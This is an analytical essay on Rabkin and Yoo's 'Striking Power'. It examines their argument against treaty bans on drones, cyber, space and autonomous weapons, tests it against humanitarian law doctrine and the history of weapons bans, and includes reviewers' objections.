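# John Yoo and Jeremy Rabkin's Case Against Weapons Bans in "Striking Power"

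## What does "Striking Power" argue, and against whom?

In *Striking Power* (2017), Jeremy Rabkin and John Yoo argue that governments should not use treaties to ban or tightly restrict robotic, cyber and space weapons before states have had experience with them in war. The book covers armed drones, attacks on computer networks, anti-satellite weapons and autonomous weapons. Autonomous weapons, which campaigners call "killer robots", select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Rabkin and Yoo's case against bans reflects their broader view that the rules of war should grow out of what states do when they fight, and they distrust rules that diplomats write in advance.

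Rabkin teaches law at George Mason University and previously spent more than two decades in Cornell's government department. Yoo teaches law at the University of California, Berkeley. From 2001 to 2003 he served in the US Justice Department, where he argued that fighters captured in Afghanistan were not entitled to prisoner-of-war status under the Geneva Conventions. Critics read his later work on the law of war with that in mind.

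### The legal background

Two separate bodies of law deal with armed force. The law on going to war (*jus ad bellum*) covers whether a state may use force. Its central text is the United Nations Charter of 1945, which is usually read as permitting force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's authority. The law on conduct in war (*jus in bello*), usually called international humanitarian law (IHL), covers how a state may fight, and it binds both sides equally, whoever started the war. Rabkin and Yoo give the example of German soldiers in the Second World War, who were not war criminals just for serving in a war of aggression, but were if they deliberately killed civilians.

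"Striking Power" uses this separation to answer critics of drones. Philip Alston, a United Nations human rights expert, objected that drones "make it easier to kill without risk to a State's forces". Rabkin and Yoo reply that this worry concerns the decision to go to war, and cannot make a weapon unlawful under the rules on how to fight. That is a fair reply under existing law, but a weaker one against a proposal for a new treaty, because states may agree to give up a weapon for any reason, including the fear that it makes wars easier to start.

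The two IHL duties that matter most here are distinction and proportionality. Distinction requires a force to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Suppose a commander wants to bomb a power station that supplies both an army headquarters and a town. The commander must first decide whether the station counts as a military objective. If it does, the commander must still weigh the harm to the town against the military gain.

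These duties bind states through treaties and customary law. A treaty binds the states that join it. Customary law is unwritten. It forms when states generally follow a practice and believe the law requires it, and it binds even states that never signed a treaty. The difference matters for Additional Protocol I (AP I), the 1977 treaty that added detailed targeting rules to the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not ratified it, and President Reagan told the Senate in 1987 that it was "fundamentally and irreconcilably flawed". Many lawyers nonetheless treat its main targeting rules as customary law, which would bind American forces anyway, but "Striking Power" rejects that view.

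States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under another treaty, the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which they use to negotiate limits on particular weapons. The CCW works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

### The opponents

In 2012, Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic called for a ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons. The next year, Human Rights Watch and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that presses governments for a treaty. Rabkin and Yoo argue directly against the Human Rights Watch position, and against United Nations rapporteurs and several academics who want a ban or a moratorium.

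They also argue against the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes and interprets IHL. Its former president Jakob Kellenberger asked what would follow if engineers could not reliably program an autonomous weapon to obey IHL on a real battlefield. They also object to the ICRC's much earlier role in spreading the rules of AP I, and they title their chapter on that history "How the Law of War Was Hijacked".

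The third group is the practitioners and scholars of IHL. Vitkowsky (2017), in *Will Emerging Weapons Change the Law of War?*, notes that Yoo and Rabkin refer to them as "specialists" and that the book's polemical tone seems to invite their anger. Vitkowsky is sympathetic to the book, which he called "fine and serious". He chaired the international law group of the Federalist Society, an association of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

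A typical target is the Tallinn Manual, a set of rules for cyber warfare that academics and other experts drafted under NATO's auspices. It binds no government, and its drafters rely heavily on AP I. Since no state has ever fought an acknowledged cyber war, Rabkin and Yoo see no practice that could have formed customary law on the subject. They also argue that weaker states favour strict rules in the hope of holding back stronger ones, and that scholars favour them because they are comfortable with what they know. That may be true of some of them, but it doesn't show whether a given rule is good.

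### The argument in five steps

The authors do not number their premises. Set out in order, the case runs as follows.

1. **New weapons are more precise.** Rabkin and Yoo describe a drone that follows a suspected commander for weeks and strikes when no civilians are near. Bomber crews in the Second World War had to drop large numbers of unguided bombs to have a fair chance of hitting one building. The authors' cyber example is Stuxnet, a virus that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges without directly injuring anyone.

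2. **Precision lowers the harm of war.** In NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, critics complained that pilots stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid Serbian air defences and so bombed less accurately. NATO put civilian deaths at about 500. Drones, the authors argue, could have flown lower, because no pilot would have been at risk. They add a point about bargaining. Wars often begin because governments misjudge each other's strength or resolve, and a small, exact strike can correct the mistake before a larger war starts.

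3. **Bans made before use rest on ignorance.** Nobody yet knows everything these weapons will do, or which countries they will favour. A treaty written now would lay down rules, which fix the answer in advance. The authors prefer standards, such as "reasonable", which leave the answer to people who will judge later and know more.

4. **Rivals will not keep them.** Some states stand to gain far more than others from robots and cyber attacks, so a ban would cost them unequal amounts and tempt the losers to cheat. Inspectors could not catch the cheats, in the authors' view, because the same computers and robots serve civilian industry. No central authority exists to punish them either.

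5. **Bans are therefore both futile and harmful.** States that want the weapons will build them, while states that honour the treaty lose a less bloody way to fight. A summary for the Federalist Society's *Striking Power* podcast gives the conclusion in one line: efforts to constrain the new technologies are "not only doomed" but "dangerous".

Yoo and Rabkin's claim that weapons bans are futile is hard to reconcile with their claim that bans do harm. If nobody obeys a ban, the precise weapons stay in use and the world loses nothing by the treaty. Their argument needs law-abiding states to comply while their enemies do not, and they describe this case, in which those who honour the old rules fight at a disadvantage. But a government that expects to lose from a treaty can stay out of it, as the United States stayed out of AP I and the Ottawa Convention, the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel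 landmines. The harm would then fall on states that had chosen to accept it, unless the treaty's rules became customary law and bound the others too. Much of the argument about weapons therefore depends on Yoo and Rabkin's dispute over customary law.

A second tension is that "Striking Power" says the effects of autonomous weapons are too uncertain for anyone to draft a sensible ban, yet promises that these weapons will make wars shorter and milder. The same uncertainty weakens that promise. One possible answer is that uncertainty favours waiting, since states can always write a treaty later. That works only if a treaty is still achievable once armies rely on the weapons, and Yoo and Rabkin themselves stress how reluctant armies are to give up an advantage.

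### What precision is for

In their most contentious proposal, Rabkin and Yoo would permit attacks on purely civilian infrastructure, such as power lines, communications networks or financial systems, when this would cause less death and destruction than attacking military facilities. The purpose would be to pressure enemy leaders into giving way. They would still prohibit deliberate attacks on civilians themselves. Even so, the proposal would undo much of the principle of distinction as AP I defines it, and Vitkowsky judges it probably the most radical legal claim in the book.

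"Striking Power" argues that terrorism, rogue states and the spread of nuclear weapons call for more frequent use of force at lower intensity, and that defenders of international order are now too slow to act. A more accurate weapon should hurt fewer people if it is used against the same targets on the same occasions, but Yoo and Rabkin want more targets and more occasions. Total harm then depends on how many extra attacks follow as well as on how much harm each one does, and the number of attacks can't be inferred from a drone's accuracy.

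Vitkowsky doubts that cyber attacks would do so little harm to civilians. Yoo and Rabkin describe the effect of some limited attacks on civilian systems as "inconvenience". Vitkowsky answers that a power cut darkens traffic lights, slows ambulances and endangers hospital patients. While he was writing, hospitals in Texas were evacuating infants from intensive care because Hurricane Harvey might stop their respirators. In his other review, *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict* (2017), he adds that computer viruses often escape their targets, and among those that did he lists Stuxnet, which is Yoo and Rabkin's best example of a harmless strike.

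He also objects to the idea of force as a signal. A weapon can hit exactly what its operator intended and still produce a political reaction that nobody intended. One government may mean a strike as a restrained warning, while another takes it as the start of a war. Yoo and Rabkin allow that leaders may misjudge an enemy's resolve, but their hopes for earlier settlement depend on the signal usually being understood.

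### The exceptions the authors accept

Rabkin and Yoo write that they "are not arguing for a world without law." They would keep the customary prohibitions on unnecessary suffering and wanton destruction. They would also protect hospitals, historic monuments and buildings devoted to religion, art or science, as long as nobody uses them for military purposes.

Yoo and Rabkin also make exceptions for some weapons treaties. According to Vitkowsky, they grant that bans on chemical weapons have been relatively successful and that states have agreed on limits for nuclear weapons. They observe that states have generally refrained from using gas against each other since the First World War, though they consider Syria's use of it a serious test of the ban. On nuclear arms, they reason that a country with a large arsenal gains almost nothing from more warheads, so two rivals can make cuts together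 and remain in the same position as before. Russia had already gone below the New START treaty's ceilings of 1,550 warheads and 700 launchers before the United States approved the treaty.

Yoo and Rabkin conclude from these cases that limits on a weapon can hold when it kills indiscriminately or gives neither side a lasting advantage, as long as each side can also check what the other has. They deny that robotic and cyber weapons meet these conditions.

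Rabkin and Yoo oppose a general ban on space weapons, but they suggest that the United States could propose a narrow international ban on weapons that strike the ground from space. Planners have imagined satellites that drop tungsten rods, about 20 feet long and a foot thick, which would hit the ground at 36,000 feet per second with the force of a small nuclear weapon. Such a weapon might reach its target 12 to 15 minutes after launch. Rabkin and Yoo fear that leaders with so little warning would be tempted to fire their own vulnerable nuclear missiles first. They also want the nuclear powers to agree not to attack the satellites that warn of missile launches, though they expect deterrence to enforce that promise more than any treaty text.

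Yoo and Rabkin give practical reasons for the narrow ban. The United States has other ways to hit distant targets, so it would give up less than its rivals, and observers could easily detect the heavy launches that such a weapon needs. But the rods are still a concept and, by Yoo and Rabkin's own estimate, decades from use. They oppose early bans, yet they recommend this one based on a forecast about how frightened leaders would behave. So by their own reasoning, ignorance of how a weapon performs in war cannot be enough to rule out a treaty. Their case against a ban on autonomous weapons therefore has to rest on the claims that such weapons would reduce harm and that no one could verify the ban.

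## Why do Yoo and Rabkin prefer state practice to treaties?

Rabkin and Yoo argue that good law about a weapon comes from states that have already fought with it. Commanders learn what the weapon does, governments learn what their enemies will tolerate, and over many wars a common practice turns into law. "Wars come first and the law follows," they write. Their main example is the duty to distinguish combatants from civilians. They say armies followed this duty for centuries before any general treaty declared it.

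### Rules and standards

Yoo and Rabkin base their preference for practice over treaties on a familiar distinction in legal theory between rules and standards. A rule ties the outcome to a single fact. Their example is contributory negligence, an old doctrine of accident law that barred injured people from recovering anything if they were partly at fault. A standard, such as "reasonable care", lets a judge weigh everything that happened. Rules take little effort to apply and their results are easy to predict, but they give bad answers in cases their writers did not foresee. Standards take more time and information but more often give the right answer. Rules therefore favour the people who write the law over those who apply it later, and standards do the opposite.

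The analogy with accident law is weak in one respect. A neutral court applies the standard in accident cases, but in war the commander who wants to attack applies it first, often in a hurry. Rabkin and Yoo distrust the courts that might review the decision afterwards, yet without a neutral judge each side is left to judge its own conduct. They are especially critical of the International Criminal Court, which had reached three convictions in its first fifteen years.

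Their best answer is that other states also judge whether force was reasonable. Allies can withdraw support, and an enemy can take reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts meant to punish a violation and stop it. Yoo and Rabkin quote an old English treatise: "Reprisals cannot be dispensed with". But retaliation works only if both sides can recognise a violation, and a vague standard makes that harder. An enemy can tell at once whether someone has used gas, but the two sides can disagree about whether force was unreasonable.

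### What is wrong with AP I?

Delegates negotiated AP I in Geneva between 1974 and 1977, before desktop computers, cruise missiles or satellite positioning. North Vietnam conquered South Vietnam during the negotiations. Rabkin and Yoo argue that the treaty preserved the views of that decade, particularly those of the newly independent countries, which held the majority. Many of these countries feared both Western air forces and rebels at home.

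The drafting history gives this charge some support. The ICRC had proposed two treaties, one for wars between states and one for civil wars. The civil war treaty shrank from 47 articles to 27 and lost its proportionality rule. AP I, which covers wars between states, became stricter than the ICRC's draft. It forbade reprisals against civilian objects, and it extended prisoner-of-war protection to guerrillas who carry weapons openly only around the time of an attack. It also forbade armies to use civilians as shields, but it left an attacker's duties towards those civilians unchanged. Yoo and Rabkin conclude that AP I rewards the side that hides among civilians.

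A biased origin doesn't show that a particular rule is bad, though, and the treaty's membership has long extended beyond the 1970s majority. Britain ratified in 1998 and France in 2002. Rabkin (2014), in *Anglo-American Dissent From the European Law of War*, counts 174 parties, including Russia and China. Rabkin and Yoo can reply that several Western states joined with reservations, some of which kept a right of reprisal, and that most members rarely fight.

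Greenwood supports the complaint that weapons law is out of date, writing in *The Law of Weaponry at the Start of the New Millennium* that much of it has a "distinctly anachronistic feel". But his example is the century-old ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, which Rabkin and Yoo want to keep. An old norm is evidently not defective if it is broad enough to cover new cases. Rabkin and Yoo make a similar point about American courts, which applied an eighteenth-century ban on unreasonable searches to thermal cameras and GPS trackers.

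Parts of AP I are broad in this way. Its proportionality test depends on whether expected civilian harm would be "excessive", which is a standard. Rabkin and Yoo attack it as too vague, since there is no common measure for dead civilians and captured ground. A treaty can be too rigid in one article and too vague in another, but a general preference for standards cannot fix both problems. Rabkin and Yoo could make a better reply, that interpreters make the standard more rigid. The ICRC writes in its commentary on AP I that incidental civilian losses "should never be extensive". On that reading, no military gain could justify heavy civilian losses.

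Article 36 raises a similar question of interpretation. It obliges a state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether its use would be unlawful "in some or all circumstances". Rabkin and Yoo say that a literal reading would prohibit almost any new weapon that someone could misuse. That goes too far, because the article only requires a state to find out what the law forbids. Using a rifle is unlawful in some circumstances, such as when a soldier aims it at a prisoner, and a review would record that limit. Each government also reviews its own weapons and doesn't need outside approval of the result.

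Article 36 assumes that new weapons will keep arriving and gives states a way to apply old law to them. Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, two American law professors who are sceptical of a ban on autonomous weapons, also favour thorough legal review of them. Yoo and Rabkin's more practical worry is that campaigners use the article to contest weapons still in development, and that this pressure falls mainly on governments that listen to campaigners.

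### Who pays for keeping the rules?

States that keep the rules of war can be at a disadvantage against states that break them, because no police or court stands above both. Rabkin and Yoo quote Winston Churchill's protest against having "all the disadvantages of being the gentleman" while the enemy enjoyed the advantages of being the cad. In their view, Additional Protocol I makes this worse by taking away reprisals, which the injured side traditionally used to enforce the law itself.

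The premise is plausible where a rule makes armies lose battles. Yoo and Rabkin cite a 2016 study by the High Level Military Group, a body of officers and officials from democratic countries. The group examined American, Israeli, French and Colombian campaigns against irregular forces and found that Western caution came at a "grave tactical price". But it also found that all these governments had restrained their armies more than AP I requires. Yoo and Rabkin take this as a sign that public expectations, as well as legal advice, held the armies back. If so, abandoning AP I would remove only some of these limits.

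### "Instant custom"

Rabkin and Yoo call it instant "custom" when a court or a body of experts declares a treaty's rules to be customary law, and so binding on states that refused to sign. They use the term because such rules rest on the promises of many governments instead of long practice in war.

Their leading example comes from the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court that hears disputes between states. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the court observed that a great many states had joined humanitarian treaties and said that the resulting rules "indicate the normal conduct and behaviour expected of States". Rabkin and Yoo object that on this view custom can never change, since four decades of military action at odds with AP I are not treated as evidence against it.

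When Yoo and Rabkin quote the opinion, they leave out the court's statement that most of these treaty rules "had already become customary". The court was claiming that the treaties recorded older law. It said that all states must follow the provisions of AP I that merely expressed existing custom when they were adopted. It also declined to find a customary ban on nuclear weapons in a long series of UN General Assembly resolutions, in part because nuclear states still relied on deterrence. The court gave state practice considerable weight, so the opinion is a poor example of instant custom.

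Yoo and Rabkin could still say that the court asserted the older custom without proving it. Rabkin supplies the historical argument. Article 48 of AP I, titled "Basic Rule", requires armies to direct operations only against military objectives. The ICRC's commentary traces this principle to an 1868 declaration, but that declaration dealt with explosive bullets and the suffering of soldiers. The Hague Regulations of 1907 banned the bombardment of undefended towns, which implies that an army could bombard defended ones. Leading British and American jurists of the period openly denied that civilian property was immune. This is good evidence that not all of the Basic Rule is ancient, but much weaker evidence about what custom requires today. Yoo and Rabkin object to freezing the law in 1977, so they can hardly insist on custom as it stood in 1945.

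The ICRC's three-volume study of customary law, published in 2005, is easier to criticize. According to Rabkin and Yoo, it treats nearly every provision of AP I as custom and relies more on what governments say than on what they do. For Britain's view on bombing civilian objects, it cites a speech Neville Chamberlain made in February 1938, before Britain's bombing campaign against German cities. It also cites speeches by Hafez al-Assad and Saddam Hussein, whose forces acted quite differently from what the speeches said, and statements by Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International, which are not states.

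The Tallinn Manual applies the same method to cyber war, which nobody has openly fought. About twenty experts wrote the first edition between 2009 and 2012, and every rule needed their unanimous agreement. According to Vitkowsky, Rabkin and Yoo think the least destructive answer to a cyber attack might be a matching attack on the enemy's networks. If AP I's targeting rules already forbid this as custom, the drafters have, in Rabkin and Yoo's words, "assume[d] away the most important questions". The Pentagon's 2015 law of war manual is more guarded and calls the rules for cyber operations "not well-settled".

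The experts did leave some of these questions open, such as how to treat an attack that crashes a major stock exchange. According to *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, they could not agree because some doubted that financial loss alone counts as damage. Existing custom still limits cyber war, even without cyber practice, because the customary ban on deliberately killing civilians applies whatever the weapon. Rabkin and Yoo accept that ban, and their scepticism is better founded where the type of harm is new, such as lost data or a network that stops working for a day.

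### Practice and belief

The second element of customary law, the belief in a legal duty, lets lawyers tell a new rule from a repeated violation. Governments express their legal beliefs in words, so the ICRC has a fair reason to collect speeches and manuals.

The Kosovo war, Yoo and Rabkin's best modern evidence, also poses a problem for their argument. NATO hit power stations, bridges and broadcasting towers, and the American general Michael Short said he had wanted Belgrade's leading citizens to wake up without power or water and ask their president why. But military lawyers defended the strikes by arguing that the targets also served Serbian forces. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, the International Court of Justice held that a state confirms a rule when it excuses its conduct under an exception to that rule. By that reasoning, the Kosovo strikes did not weaken the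 rule that civilian objects are immune from attack.

Rabkin and Yoo complain that the lawyers "turned somersaults". They urge governments to admit that they attack civilian targets to put pressure on their enemies. Their legal argument needs this admission, because customary law could change if powerful states openly claimed a right to make such attacks and other states went along. So far, governments have preferred contorted legal justifications.

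Another dispute concerns whose practice counts. Rabkin and Yoo mock the ICRC for consulting Ireland, Norway and Togo, which have seldom fought. A 1969 International Court of Justice judgment on the North Sea seabed lends them some support, since it gave weight to the practice of states "whose interests are specially affected". But the law of bombing affects a country that is bombed as much as the country that bombs it. Rabkin and Yoo's strongest point here is that a rule the main military powers reject will not restrain those powers, whatever its legal status.

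*War, Technology and the Law of Armed Conflict* notes that the United States, Israel and India recognise many provisions of AP I as customary law, though none of them has joined the treaty. Rabkin and Yoo concede that the United States has always regarded much of the text as a restatement of accepted practice. The disputes concern a smaller set of issues, including reprisals, the status of guerrillas and how far the protection of civilian property extends.

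### The submarine comparison

Perez (2019), in *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love the Bots*, argues that Rabkin and Yoo reason like Germany's lawyers in the First World War. He draws on the historian Isabel Hull, who compared how Germany and Britain treated submarines under the law. Under the old rules, a warship could sink a merchant vessel only after getting its passengers and crew to safety. A submarine had no room for them and was in danger whenever it surfaced.

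German lawyers answered that these rules had developed for cruisers. Because no agreement covered submarines, they argued, the law had a gap that a state could fill as its interests required. They added that a quick war was the most humane. British lawyers relied on precedents from custom, state practice and the rulings of prize courts, which decided cases about captured ships. They argued that the principle behind these precedents, saving passengers and crew, applied to every vessel, old or new.

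Perez rightly sees a likeness to the German method in "Striking Power". Rabkin and Yoo also say that the existing rules predate the weapon, that no practice covers it yet, and that using it freely would shorten wars. The comparison is awkward for them because Britain was arguing from custom. Customary law, read in the common-law way they admire, can restrain a new weapon from its first day in service, so preferring custom to treaties does not by itself give anyone a period to experiment freely.

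Yoo and Rabkin have two replies. First, they too would apply general customary principles to new weapons, and they agree with the British on substance. Rabkin describes an Anglo-American tradition that let navies seize enemy property but whose lawyers condemned the drowning of crews. In 1924 J. M. Spaight, a legal analyst at Britain's air ministry, offered a similar bargain for bombing: "property to destroy if you will give me life to save". Second, later practice moved toward Germany's position. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day of Pearl Harbor, and the Nuremberg tribunal did not punish German admirals for waging it after the American admiral Chester Nimitz acknowledged similar tactics. This supports Yoo and Rabkin's prediction about how states behave more than their claim that practice produces humane law.

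### A barracks or a power grid?

Suppose a state at war wants its neighbour to leave a disputed province. It can bomb a barracks, expecting to kill 150 soldiers and 5 civilians who live nearby. Or it can use a computer virus to cut the power in a city of two million people for three days. The figures are invented, but they illustrate where Yoo and Rabkin disagree with AP I.

Article 52 allows attacks only on military objectives. An object qualifies if it makes an effective contribution to military action and if destroying or disabling it offers a definite military advantage at the time. The barracks plainly qualifies. The grid qualifies if it powers, for example, air-defence radar. If it serves only homes and offices, it is a civilian object and the attacker must not attack it. On the usual reading, political pressure on the enemy's leaders is not a military advantage. It is unclear whether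 article 52 covers switching something off without breaking it, because the article restricts "attacks" and the Tallinn experts disagreed about whether this counts as one.

Article 51 adds the proportionality test. For the barracks, the attacker weighs the harm to the 5 civilians against the military gain. The deaths of the 150 soldiers count as part of that gain, not as harm. The attacker would have to do the same weighing for a grid that also serves the army.

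Article 57 then requires precautions. The attacker must do what is feasible to verify the target, choose means that limit civilian harm, and give warning where circumstances permit. If several military objectives offer a similar advantage, the attacker must pick the one that endangers civilians least. AP I therefore contains a least-harm test, but it applies only to choices between military objectives, so if the grid is purely civilian, AP I permits the bombing and forbids the blackout.

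Rabkin and Yoo would remove that limit and choose whichever attack threatens less death and destruction overall. They would prefer the blackout if it killed nobody. The most attractive feature of their test is that it counts soldiers' lives. They also cite a 2005 ruling by a claims commission in The Hague, which held that Ethiopia lawfully bombed an Eritrean power plant. The commission counted "effective pressure to end an armed conflict" as a military advantage. But it had accepted the plant as a military objective, so the ruling does not apply to a purely civilian grid.

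Vitkowsky objects that blackouts kill people. Besides the dangers to traffic and hospitals, he mentions failed air conditioning in hot weather, and shortages and riots when refrigeration stops. It would take few such deaths to make starting with a blackout deadlier than bombing the barracks at once. Let *K* be the deaths from bombing the barracks, *B* the deaths from the blackout, and *p* the chance that the blackout makes the enemy give way. If the blackout fails, the attacker bombs the barracks anyway. Leaving aside what follows either attack, starting with the blackout kills *B* + (1 − *p*)*K* people on average, which is less than *K* only if *B* is smaller than *pK*. With 155 deaths at the barracks and a one-in-five chance of success, the blackout saves lives on average only if it kills fewer than 31 people, or about one resident in 65,000. The people killed by the blackout would also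 be civilians instead of soldiers.

Rabkin and Yoo can answer that their test already includes these deaths and would rule out a blackout that caused too many. An attacker could spare the hospitals' supply or restore power after a few hours. They also note that the UN Charter lets the Security Council cut off a country's trade and impose a blockade, measures that can hurt a whole population for far longer. These are fair points, but they depend on a good estimate of the harm beforehand, and *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict* warns that the harm to people will often "defy accurate prediction". The attacker would usually make the estimate and has a reason to guess low, so a fixed rule is safer than a standard, even though it will sometimes lead an attacker to bomb a barracks when a short blackout would have done less harm.

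## Do treaties that ban weapons fail?

Rabkin and Yoo draw on history to predict that states will ignore a ban on new weapons. In *Cyber, Robotic, and Space Weapons in International Conflict*, they argue that for centuries people have called for bans on new weapons and armies have adopted them anyway. Their examples include the crossbow, the longbow, the arquebus (a forerunner of the musket) and military aircraft. In their view, the bans failed because the weapons were too effective to give up. Rabkin and Yoo (2017) make a broader claim in *Killer Robots Will Save Human Lives*, that new technology makes armies more effective because "otherwise, nations would not adopt it".

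The argument risks being circular. If adoption proves that a weapon is effective, then any weapon that states give up must have been ineffective, and no case could count against the pattern. A fair test needs separate evidence of what the weapon could do in battle.

The claim that weapons bans fail also needs a definite meaning for "fail". It could mean that the great powers refuse to join a ban, that states that accepted it break it once they are at war, or that everyone behaves as they would have without it. A treaty that Russia rejects has failed to bind Russia, but a hundred other countries may still destroy their stocks of the weapon because of it.

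### Crossbows and guns

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a church assembly under Pope Innocent II, banned using crossbows and bows against Christians. The emperor Conrad III made crossbow use punishable by death. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, survey attempts to restrict weapons since antiquity and call this one a total failure. Crossbows had spread widely by the end of the twelfth century and remained the standard archery weapon in France for several hundred years.

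Some supporters of arms control draw a similar lesson. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation compares the crossbow ban to the treaties on landmines and chemical weapons, arguing that none of them removed the insecurity that makes states want such weapons. But the council imposed its ban on kings who had made no promises to each other, so a king who dismissed his crossbowmen had no reason to expect his enemies to do the same. The ban's failure is therefore weak evidence about agreements in which each side gives up a weapon because the other does.

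Firearms fit Rabkin and Yoo's account better. Henry VIII of England restricted guns to the rich in 1523, but let every male aged 16 or over have them when he went to war with France twenty years later. Japan's rulers had more success, keeping controls in place for about 250 years, but Japan had no strong enemy nearby. From 1607 the Tokugawa government moved the country's gunsmiths to one city, paid them whether they worked or not, and ordered so few guns that a century's output could have armed only a fraction of half a million samurai. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were over 200 years old, and the government that took power in the 1860s rearmed as fast as it could.

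### Bombers and submarines

Aircraft are a harder case for defenders of bans. In 1899 governments meeting in The Hague agreed not to drop projectiles from balloons for five years. In 1907 they renewed the ban, alongside the rule against bombarding undefended towns. A month into the First World War, a German airship bombed Liège and killed nine civilians.

World War II began with more restraint. President Roosevelt asked the warring governments not to bomb civilians, and Britain, France and Germany agreed. Germany then bombed Warsaw, arguing that the city had defences and so fell outside the 1907 rule. Poland could hardly strike back, but Britain could, and Hitler ordered his forces to attack only military targets there. That restraint ended after 24 August 1940, when several German bombers lost their way at night and hit central London. Britain bombed Berlin in return, and Germany began the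 Blitz.

Scharre and Lamberth blame the collapse on the rule itself, which allowed attacks on factories and railways inside cities when bombs were too inaccurate to spare the houses around them. Each side believed it was only retaliating. The military value of bombing cities doesn't explain the collapse, because terrified civilians never forced their governments to surrender, despite what air strategists had promised. If inaccurate bombs wrecked the rule, accurate ones should make such a rule easier to keep, which is a better argument for Rabkin and Yoo than their general pattern.

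In 1980 states adopted a CCW protocol that forbids air attacks with incendiary weapons on targets in populated areas, which would have outlawed the fire-bombing of the 1940s. Syria's government and Russia have since used incendiaries against civilians in Syria, and Scharre and Lamberth rate the protocol's success as mixed.

Efforts to control submarines also failed, but submarines were never banned. Russia proposed a ban in 1899 and Britain proposed one at the Washington naval conference of 1921–22, but other delegations refused both times. The naval treaties of 1930 and 1936 instead held submarines to the old rules on attacking merchant ships, which had already proved unworkable for them in the First World War. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his navy to comply. He relaxed the order within weeks because Britain was arming its merchant ships and they were reporting submarines'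 positions by radio.

### Why did the ban on gas last?

The first ban on gas failed as badly as the rules on bombing. The Hague declaration of 1899 covered only gas-filled projectiles. When Germany released 170 tons of chlorine at Ypres in April 1915, it argued that it had complied because its soldiers had opened canisters by hand. Britain and France then used gas too. By 1918 the armies had fired 66 million gas shells, yet gas caused less than 1 percent of the war's deaths.

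States banned gas again in the Geneva Protocol of 1925. All the major powers entered the Second World War with chemical weapons, but none used gas on the battlefield against an enemy that could reply in kind on any meaningful scale. Japan did use gas in China, which had no chemical weapons. Scharre and Lamberth attribute the restraint mainly to fear of retaliation and to the discovery that gas would not win battles. They also cite the economist Thomas Schelling's point that both sides can recognise "no gas" as a limit without talking, whereas "some gas" raises questions about how much, where and against whom.

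Rabkin and Yoo accept chemical weapons as an exception to their pattern. Expanding bullets, which the 1899 conference also banned, are harder to dismiss. Police forces choose them because they stop a person more reliably and are less likely to pass through the body and hit a bystander. Armies could easily issue them too, but have generally kept to the ban. Even American forces use them only in narrow situations such as hostage rescue, although the United States never joined the declaration and denies that it is customary law.

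The ban on blinding lasers, a CCW protocol of 1995, is a still more direct challenge, because states adopted it before any army had fielded the weapon. It prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently but permits "dazzlers", which blind them temporarily. Many armed forces could build the prohibited kind, and none has fielded it. But states gave up little by accepting the ban, since a dazzler can also put an enemy soldier out of action.

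### What separates success from failure?

Scharre and Lamberth argue that these results depend on whether states want a restriction and whether they can make it work. States weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible they find it, and military value usually matters more. A restriction is most likely to work if it draws a clear line, armies can respect that line in wartime, each side can see what the other is doing, and few states need to agree. Scharre and Lamberth find that it matters little whether the agreement is legally binding. In war, states keep to it mainly because they fear that an enemy will respond in kind.

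Yoo gives a recent example of restraint without that fear. He told Ben Weingarten, in *John Yoo on Killer Robots, Space Weapons, and The Future of Warfare* (2017), that the Obama administration held back its cyber weapons in the hope that Russia and China would do the same, and that both took advantage. If he is right, this is evidence against one-sided restraint more than against treaties, since neither rival had promised anything in return.

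Scharre and Lamberth's summary table lists 44 attempts, of which they class six as failures and three as short-lived. That is far from constant failure, but it shouldn't be read as a success rate, because many of the successes concern weapons that few governments wanted, such as weapons on the moon. "Horribleness" is also hard to judge in advance. Scharre and Lamberth concede that it isn't obvious why blinding a soldier with a laser is worse than killing one. Their criteria may therefore describe past results better than they predict new ones.

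Some agreements did restrain clearly valuable weapons. In 1922 five naval powers capped their battleships and aircraft carriers, and naval limits lasted 14 years. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union banned all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and that treaty survived until 2019. Both agreements needed only a few parties, and both broke down when the balance of power changed. Japan resented its smaller share of ships. Russia complained that the missile treaty left China free to build such missiles, and tested forbidden missiles itself. Rabkin and Yoo can fairly cite these endings, but several decades of restraint between rivals is more than their pattern allows for.

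Good evidence supports Rabkin and Yoo's fear of cheating. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors, while secretly building a massive germ-weapons programme that lasted into the 1990s. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has inspectors, who by 2022 had verified the destruction of 99 percent of the stocks that states had declared, but Syria used gas even after joining. Inspections are less necessary for weapons that are hard to hide, such as a battleship in a shipyard.

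### The Ottawa Convention and the Convention on Cluster Munitions

These two treaties are a good test of the claim that useful weapons survive any ban, since armies had used both weapons widely and some armies still valued them. Both treaties were negotiated outside the consensus system. The CCW's 1980 rules on mines only regulated where and how armies could lay them, and many fighters ignored the rules. By the mid-1990s, more than 110 million mines lay in 68 countries.

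At a CCW conference in 1995, only 14 states supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines. Campaign groups and those governments then planned to pursue a ban outside the CCW. Seventy-five states met in Ottawa in October 1996, where Canada challenged them to return the following year and negotiate a treaty. In 1997, 122 states signed it. Erickson notes in *Changing History?* that people had considered such a treaty impossible less than a decade earlier. Many of the same groups then campaigned against cluster munitions, and 94 states signed that ban in Oslo in 2008.

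Great powers could not block these treaties, but they did not have to join them. In *The Ottawa Mine Ban Convention*, a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Groves and Bromund (2010) objected that the Ottawa process undermined American sovereignty and that a ban would weaken the defence of Korea. The sovereignty objection is weaker than the military one, because the United States stayed out of the treaty.

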